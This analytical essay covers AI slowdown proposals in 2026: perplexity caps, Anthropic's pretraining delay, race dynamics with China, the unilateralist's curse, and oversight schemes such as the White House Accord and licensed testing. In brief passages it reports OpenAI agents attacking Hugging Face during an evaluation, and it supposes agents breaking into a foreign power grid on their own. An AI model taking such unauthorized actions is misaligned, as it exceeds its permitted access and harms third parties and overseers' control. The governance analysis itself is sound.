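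That number is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate its logarithm, a developer has the model predict each token in a text it hasn't seen, takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averages these and removes the minus sign. A lower score is better. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the scores in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* translate like this:

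| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross an agreed score until they can monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone for monitoring is a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He thinks AI could help produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

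OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of capping how much frontier AI could improve each year. Capabilities could keep rising under that cap even if safety work failed, whereas Pachocki's limit would hold them at one level until it succeeded.

Publishing the scores was itself a first step that put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because it showed competitors how far the company had got. But perplexity is a seriously flawed measure because it leaves out improvements that come after pretraining, including those from step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over those years.

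Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. An independent evaluator could solve much of this by testing every model on the same hidden text and calculating scores per character, but companies would have to give the evaluator access to their unreleased models.

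PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei later welcomed the metric as a step toward a common measure. Welcoming the metric is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to stop at a particular score.

### The two statements of November 30

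Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

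Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up 70% of a 60-day lead and 47% of a 90-day lead.

The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research that will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But it also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Those transfers could slow it down for much longer than six weeks.

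Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

The waiting period is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human help. If a company trained a new model every 91 days, a 14-day wait would still let it use its newest model for this research 85% of the time. A 60-day wait would reduce that to 34%, and a 90-day wait to about 1%. The company could keep using its older models, so the research would slow rather than stop.

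A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which the industry could raise as safety improves. They said developers should have to prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed similar standards, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

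We would expect that complaint from a developer in an assurance game, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI is in one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company also benefits if its rival slows down, so each has a reason to call publicly for a slowdown. OpenAI's statement announced no new delay to match Anthropic's. We also can't tell from the order of the two statements whether one prompted the other. OpenAI's statement built on the proposal Pachocki had made the week before, and it came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release.

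#### What continued in the meantime

Neither company stopped releasing products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. When the company announced the pause in general releases, its newest models were three weeks old.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This suggests Hassabis's support for slowing down had little immediate effect on Google's products. But developers begin work on a model long before they release it, so these launches don't show whether Google has changed its plans for later models.

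#### The stock market listing

The second essay came 11 days after Anthropic went public. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 filing for the listing, according to Tech Trenches, so investors who read the filing knew about the delay before they bought shares, though not about everything in the essay. This counts against any suspicion that the company waited until it had investors' money before telling them about the delay.

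Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But many investors already knew about the delay, and the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing.

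The author may also have published then to influence the new Congress. Democrats were about to take control of it in January, and much of the essay proposes legislation. This too is only an inference from the dates.

### Would China take the lead?

A common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk examined this objection in December 2026 and concluded that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think.

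The paper estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American advances. It compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They can distill American models, adopt methods that others have already tested, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, or steal secrets.

The larger estimate relies on work by the think tank IFP. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag Epoch AI observed, which gives the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on the value of distillation is scarce.

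#### Limiting computing power

One way to slow down is to restrict what companies use to develop AI, such as computing power or automated research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead this way but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. Having 16 times as much computing power is a lead of four doublings, and if all four are worth the same, each adds about 3.25 months to the lead. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose about half of a 6.5-month lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose all of it, assuming Chinese companies still gained as much from distillation.

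#### Holding models back

In the other scenario, American companies keep developing at the same speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it immediately. A Chinese competitor that learns from it catches up seven months later, in August. If the American company instead holds the model until July, the competitor can't catch up by learning from it until the following February. That is 13 months after the model was finished, about as long as the competitor would have needed on its own.

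In this example, the delay increases the American lead from seven months to 13. That is the most favorable case, because it assumes the competitor learns nothing until the release. If the competitor can steal the weights or pick up the main ideas from published research, the lead grows by less.

American companies may also be able to cut off some of this learning without delaying anything. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If so, holding models back would add less to the lead, because the protections would already block much of the learning that a delay is meant to prevent. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and users can still see the actions a coding model takes even if they can't see its reasoning. Coding is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones and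 where ChinaTalk says the safety risks may be greatest.

#### How long a slowdown could last

These estimates leave much more room for a six-week delay than for the "extra year or two" in Amodei's first essay. Suppose critical abilities are 12 months away, and American companies gain an extra year by working at half speed. They would then make 12 months' worth of progress in 24 months, while Chinese companies would make 24 months' worth if they kept up their present pace. If the Chinese companies started seven months behind, they would finish five months ahead. If they started 13 months behind, as they might without American models to learn from, they would finish one month behind.

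By the same arithmetic, an extra two years would let Chinese companies take the lead in either case, unless they slowed down too. Amodei wants to slow them with tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against theft and distillation. His case for a long slowdown therefore depends on those policies working, or on an agreement with China.

Other American companies are a more immediate threat than China to a company that slows down alone. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but most of a 60-day lead over OpenAI or Google. The danger that China will take the lead is therefore a much better argument against a long national slowdown than against a short delay by one company.

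Amodei uses the danger from authoritarian states to argue against a complete pause. He also thinks that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates the reasoning with numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance when someone else does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by stopping alone. The weakness of this reasoning is that every developer may believe it is the safest, which gives each of them a reason to keep going, as in Tan's model of a race to AGI.

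Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and his critics disagree mainly about whether others can be persuaded to join. If he wouldn't, an agreement with China would not be enough to change his mind.

### Cartel, publicity or protection

When competitors agree to slow down together, it can look like a cartel. If four bakeries agreed to bake less bread, customers would suspect them of trying to raise prices. AI companies that slowed down together could likewise save on computing power and face less pressure to improve their products. The companies benefit from a joint slowdown whether it is a cartel or a safety agreement, so the payoff tables look the same for both. The important difference is whether the public benefits too.

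Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman and Brockman say they want companies to keep competing while agreeing on safety standards. An agreement that limited dangerous training but left companies free to compete on price would be easier to defend, especially if outsiders set the limits. China's *Global Times* described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The accusation has some basis, because although the plan includes eventual coordination with China, Amodei wants to keep China behind until then.

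Others see the announcements as publicity. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway.

The best evidence that the delay was real is that Anthropic disclosed it in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have led to legal trouble. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved something. METR's researchers might be able to confirm what it was, and an employee could go to the press if the delay were fake. But none of this shows whether the company would have started in November if it had cared less about safety.

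Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 all came close to a product launch or a fundraising event, though it says it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because a company with ten such events a year can have up to 210 days that fall within ten days of one. A warning published on a random date would have up to a 58% chance of falling that close to an event.

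The November essay also revived David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wants rules that favor it over its competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write them and shut others out.

The waiting period is harder to explain this way. It applies to models that are significantly more powerful than earlier ones, so it mainly restricts the companies in the lead. A company catching up could use its new model for research immediately. Anthropic also relies heavily on Claude to develop its next models, so it would lose more from the rule than a company that uses AI less in its research.

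The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts that this is regulatory capture, which he says usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public. But part of Anthropic's lobbying was private until October, when someone leaked a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Anthropic promised to revise it, and Amodei argues in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

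Some critics think Anthropic is asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI, responded to the essay by saying laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei also wants a law, because voluntary promises don't bind companies that refuse to make them.

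## Deciding when no single actor has final authority

A law can bind companies that refuse to make promises, but other actors may be able to overrule or evade whoever applies it. *Final authority* is the power to make a decision that no other actor can overturn or evade. Nobody has this power over frontier AI, because a court can suspend an agency's order, another country can ignore both, and a company can publish weights that no court can recall.

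There will probably be too many releases if any one developer can release a dangerous model, and too few if any one of several authorities can block a model. People often describe both problems as a lack of coordination, which hides this difference.

### When any one developer can go ahead

In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. His decision was enough to cause this, no matter how many other landowners had decided against importing rabbits.

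*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain the *unilateralist's curse*. Everyone in the paper's model wants what is best for all, but each person judges separately what that is and can act alone, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

Suppose five developers each have the same kind of dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%, even if none of them is greedy or reckless. With ten developers, it is 65%. In general, if each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

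The unilateralist's curse is named after the *winner's curse* in auctions. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The curse is worst when the harm isn't obvious. In the model, each developer's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error, typically about 1 in size. If the true value is −1, a single developer wrongly sees a benefit 16% of the time, and at least one of five does so 58% of the time. If the true value is −2, at least one of five makes this mistake 11% of the time.

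Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same effect whoever takes it. That fits publishing model weights or a new hacking technique, because once one actor publishes them, everyone has access. It fits a hosted model less well, since a careful developer can add safeguards and withdraw the model if they fail. But companies earn money from releases, so they are probably more likely to go ahead wrongly than honest error alone would suggest.

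### When any one authority can block

The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players*, compares political systems by who can stop a change. A *veto player* is anyone who must agree before the status quo can change, according to a review from the Independent Institute. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their aims move further apart.

If five bodies must all approve a sound release, and each independently has a 90% chance of approving it, there is a 59% chance that all five approve. The other 41% of sound releases are blocked, which is the same figure as before but for the opposite mistake. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

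However, Tsebelis's theory is mainly about disagreement rather than error. Two agencies may understand a model perfectly and still disagree because one cares more about security and the other about trade. Better tests would correct the mistakes in the five-body example, but they wouldn't settle that kind of dispute.

### When the actors make the same mistakes

Both 41% figures assume that the actors make mistakes independently, but companies that build models in similar ways and use the same public tests are likely to be wrong together. The table compares independent judgments with a case where the five actors share one judgment half the time and judge separately the other half. Each actor is wrong 10% of the time in both cases.

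| Who decides | Unsafe model released, independent errors | Unsafe model released, partly shared errors | Sound model blocked, independent errors | Sound model blocked, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 25% | Almost 0% | 5% |
| One actor, chosen in advance | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Any one of five can block | Almost 0% | 5% | 41% | 25% |

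If the five always made the same judgment, every figure in the table would be 10%. Shared mistakes therefore lessen the curse, but they also remove most of the benefit of voting. Five laboratories that rely on the same flawed test won't do much better by voting than by letting one of them decide.

If the actors share their evidence, however, they can correct each other's errors. For the release with a true value of −1, the chance of a wrongful release drops from 58% to 1.3% if five developers with independent evidence average their estimates and act on the result. Averaging would likewise cut the chance of wrongly blocking a release worth +1 that any of five authorities could otherwise block. But if all five estimates come from the same evaluator's report, averaging doesn't help, and the chance of error stays at 16%.

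A developer can also allow for the curse without talking to the others. It can consider what it would mean if it were the only one willing to release, and require stronger evidence before releasing. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four developers should release only if it estimates the benefit at 1 or more, rather than at anything above 0. When the true value is −1, this lowers the chance that at least one of them releases from 50% to 9%. A release worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

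The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* rejects the idea that the unilateralist's curse afflicts everyone who can act alone. This is correct in theory, but in practice the developer has to know roughly how many others could make the same release, and has to trust them to be cautious too. A company in a race also has good reason not to raise its own standard for release.

### How divided authority affects timing

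A developer gains most by releasing a model before anyone has settled who must consent. Suppose that five bodies each have an independent 90% chance of recognizing an unsafe model. If any one of them can stop the release beforehand, the model gets past all five only once in 100,000 times. If the model is already out and all five must agree to recall it, any one of them can block the recall, and it will happen only 59% of the time. Fable 5 lacked this protection because the Commerce Department could order its withdrawal without other bodies' agreement.

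When several authorities could decide, a developer can go to the one most likely to agree. If any of three countries can clear a model whose weights will then spread everywhere, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing it, a developer that tries all three has a 27% chance of approval. The unilateralist's curse still applies, even though each country can refuse. Meta's refusal to release a Llama model in the EU was a mild form of this, since the company avoided the regulator it found least predictable.

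Who makes the first proposal also matters. Wikisum, a collection of political science summaries, explains that in Tsebelis's theory, a veto player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer has a considerable advantage. Suppose three bodies must agree on how long developers have to wait before a release, and there is currently no wait. The bodies want waits of 30, 60 and 90 days, and each will accept any wait closer to its preference than zero. If the first body makes the offer, the wait will be 30 days. If the third does, it can get almost 60. If a fourth body that wants ten days must also agree, no wait above 20 days can pass, so the right to propose matters much less.

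Other actors may wait because a decision could be overturned. If replacing Claude would cost a contractor $6 million and waiting for an appeal would cost it $1 million, the contractor should wait if the appeal has more than a one-in-six chance of removing the ban. The Pentagon, however, moved most of its classified AI work to other models before the court decided the appeal.

In the 2026 cases, authority was divided both within the US government and between countries. CAISI tested Fable 5, the National Security Agency reportedly objected to Anthropic's plans, and the Commerce Department ordered the withdrawal. Two federal courts then disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Constantin notes that Indian developers lost both of Anthropic's models overnight because of an American order. A European laboratory that refused military work would have to rely on its contract, because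 the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defense.

Power is divided within companies too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer signs off risk assessments before more powerful training runs, according to Freedom Bunker, but the chief executive, the board and the staff who do the work all have some power over what happens next. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes reports that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected that idea and disputed the reporting. If the reports are right, outsiders can't infer from the chief executive's promises what everyone training the models is working toward.

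### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who can act alone hold back enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They could follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote among everyone able to act. If a vote is impossible, each could hold back unless they believe a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, though people are unlikely to accept that rule.

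Scientists have managed something similar. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers together. Any of them could have broken the agreement, but the pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. AI companies would have to give up far more money than these researchers did to keep a similar agreement.

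A vote also requires deciding who should take part. If only companies able to release a dangerous model can vote, one that decided not to build it has no say, so the vote leans toward release. A company that plans to ignore the result if it loses probably shouldn't vote either, because it would influence the others without being bound by the result itself. And the people who would suffer most from a bad release may not build AI. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open.

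Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly favor conformity, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses against them. For example, when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. They add that past societies often discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction.

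That reply works well for model releases in 2026, because commercial pressure already pushes developers to release. It works less well for an employee who wants to warn the public about a model, because most of the pressure is to keep quiet. A rule that developers should defer to their peers shouldn't automatically apply to whistleblowers.

### Telling rivals first

A developer could describe a model and its test results to rivals a month before release. The rivals might recognize a danger the developer had missed, perhaps because their own models had behaved in the same way. Any developer could start doing this today, and its rivals could respond within days, but it would be free to ignore them.

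Rivals could also use the month to prepare a competing launch, though some need little notice. On September 22, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker. A detailed notice might even help attackers, if explaining the risk means explaining how to break into a computer.

An outside evaluator who sees results from several companies could avoid much of this. The evaluator could warn one developer that a similar model had failed a particular test, without revealing whose model it was or when it would come out. Companies would have to give the evaluator access and agree on what information the evaluator may pass between them.

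### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the term *embedded evaluators* for the outsiders that Anthropic has promised to let in. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

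An embedded evaluator may see a training run going wrong in time for someone to stop it, while ordinary audits are done on finished models. Embedding evaluators therefore shortens the response lag. It could also make promises to slow down more believable, because rivals would learn sooner if a company was cheating.

But an evaluator who works by invitation can't stop a release. The company decides what the evaluator may see and publish, and can end the arrangement. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker, but Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking that estimate properly. Bank supervisors work for governments that can penalize a bank, which gives the bank a better reason to answer their questions.

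Using one evaluator at every company would make results easier to compare, but any mistake it made would affect all of them. Two or three independent teams would be safer, provided that a developer couldn't choose the most lenient one.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement with four layers of controls:

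- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into systems without permission.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they uncover.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord is not a law and creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies are supposed to develop common standards together. None of the four commitments requires a company to delay a model or tell its rivals about one. The Accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry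 Leaders* (2026).

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force began by telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its mandate to coordinate and report doesn't let it block a model, but agencies such as the Commerce Department keep their own powers.

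The Accord got its first deadlines on December 3, when members of the force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

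The standards are therefore due about four months after the signing. If the typical model leads for seven weeks, two or three new models could take the lead in that time. The dates still make the Accord much easier to judge. Outsiders can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is hard to say whether its controls are "robust".

The timing may also be related to Congress. Crowell & Moring note that the White House chose a light approach while calls for regulation were growing, and the companies' deadlines fall close to the start of a new Congress in January. A government that expects lawmakers to act might want its own scheme running first, so that they copy it or leave it alone. No source shows that this was the plan, and people often set deadlines for the end of a year or month.

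### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments described both in nearly the same words, though the White House wrote "SI" where China wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network on their own, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such a break-in was not deliberate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents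 involving its own models.

On November 17, the day before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss the proposed alert channel at a summit, public statements still left unclear who would staff it, what would count as an incident, and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can't report an incident until it knows that a model from its own country is responsible, and finding that out may take far longer than sending the alert.

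Either side can also stop answering during a political crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but rarely used it.

These arrangements all provide information or promises, and none of them gives anyone final authority:

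| Arrangement | Who can use it | How fast | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal testing, from June 2026 | A developer, by submitting a model | Up to 30 days before release | Any developer |
| White House Accord | Each signatory, for its own models | Minimum standards due by January 31, 2027, with no set time for fixing a problem | Companies that didn't sign, and signatories willing to accept the criticism |
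| Super Intelligence Force | The US administration | Report due within 120 days | Companies, unless an agency uses a separate legal power |
| US–China incident channel | Either government, once it is running | Promptly, but with no published time limit | Either government |

### Licensed testing and a power to block

Amodei wants a public authority that companies can't ignore. In June he argued that the voluntary testing in Trump's order should be mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal would require a risk assessment before each frontier training run. The government or testers it licensed would then examine the finished model and could block its release.

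Only the testing agency could use this power, and it could do so before a model's public release. American developers would have to obey or go to court. No such law exists yet. The nearest equivalent is an export-control order like the one against Fable 5, which can take effect immediately but was designed for a different purpose.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares testing AI before release to drug approval. Laboratories can experiment freely, but a new drug has to pass safety tests before it reaches a pharmacy. A government could use the same approach to control AI releases without slowing research. Unlike a drug, however, an AI model can attack outside computers while it is still in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent it.

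A power to block training would cover that risk, but the authority would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The authority could instead approve training in stages, with a test before each large increase in computing power. The tests would give officials evidence as training progressed, but they would also interrupt it more often and give rivals more chances to catch up.

If developers can choose among licensed testers, a developer with an unsafe model can keep trying testers until one passes it. With five testers, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing the model, this will work 41% of the time. The agency could prevent this by assigning the tester itself, or by making a failed test still count when the developer goes to another tester.

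Developers and officials also need to know what happens when the authority misses its deadline. If silence means approval, a developer can submit a complicated model just before a holiday and hope the time runs out, but if it means refusal, officials can block a model indefinitely without giving a reason. A workable rule might give the agency 30 days and allow one extension with written reasons. Anthropic and the government could have avoided part of their dispute over Fable 5 if both had known in advance what a lack of objection meant.

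Letting states go further than federal law, as Amodei wants, protects the public if Congress passes a weak law. But a company that wants to sell the same model everywhere has to satisfy the strictest state, so if several states had blocking powers, any one of them could stop a national release. Letting states add disclosure duties, but giving only one federal agency the power to block releases, would avoid most of that problem.

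### The case against a single authority

A single authority can make mistakes that nobody else can correct. In the table above, one decision-maker with a 10% error rate blocks 10% of sound models and lets through 10% of unsafe ones. Appeals only partly solve this. If developers can appeal every refusal to a second body with the same error rate, only 1% of sound models stay blocked, but 19% of unsafe ones get through. A panel of three such decision-makers, deciding by majority, would block 2.8% of sound models and let through 2.8% of unsafe ones, as long as its members judge independently.

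Officials can also abuse the power. Startup founder Brivael Le Pogam criticized Amodei's November essay for saying plenty about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker. The worry is reasonable, since one federal judge has already found that the government illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. An agency that could stop every frontier model could threaten companies with much more.

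A law could help by restricting the agency to a few named dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and requiring it to publish its tests in advance. Emergency orders could expire after, say, 14 days unless the agency showed its evidence to a court, in private if the evidence was secret. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days, so under a 14-day limit the government would have had to defend that order in court before it ended. An official could still harm a company by deliberately being slow, but the company could at least prove that a deadline had passed.

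Large companies may capture the authority, since they can hire its staff and it will need their technical help. A high threshold spares small developers but leaves the authority dealing with the same few companies every day. It could limit their influence by employing its own engineers, publishing records of its meetings with companies, and letting independent researchers challenge its tests. These measures would probably not eliminate capture, but without the authority the companies would decide for themselves.

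An American authority can't stop a foreign developer. Bostrom and colleagues made the general point that national laws may simply move the unilateralist's curse from individuals to countries. Having fewer independent decision-makers would still be an improvement. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly allowing a release, three national authorities would wrongly allow it somewhere 27% of the time, compared with 41% for five companies acting alone.

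An agreement between the main countries would do more, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Without one, an American block helps only by giving defenders time. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, keeping a dangerous model off the market for a year gives defenders about seven months before a Chinese equivalent appears, or longer if those developers would otherwise have learned from the American release.
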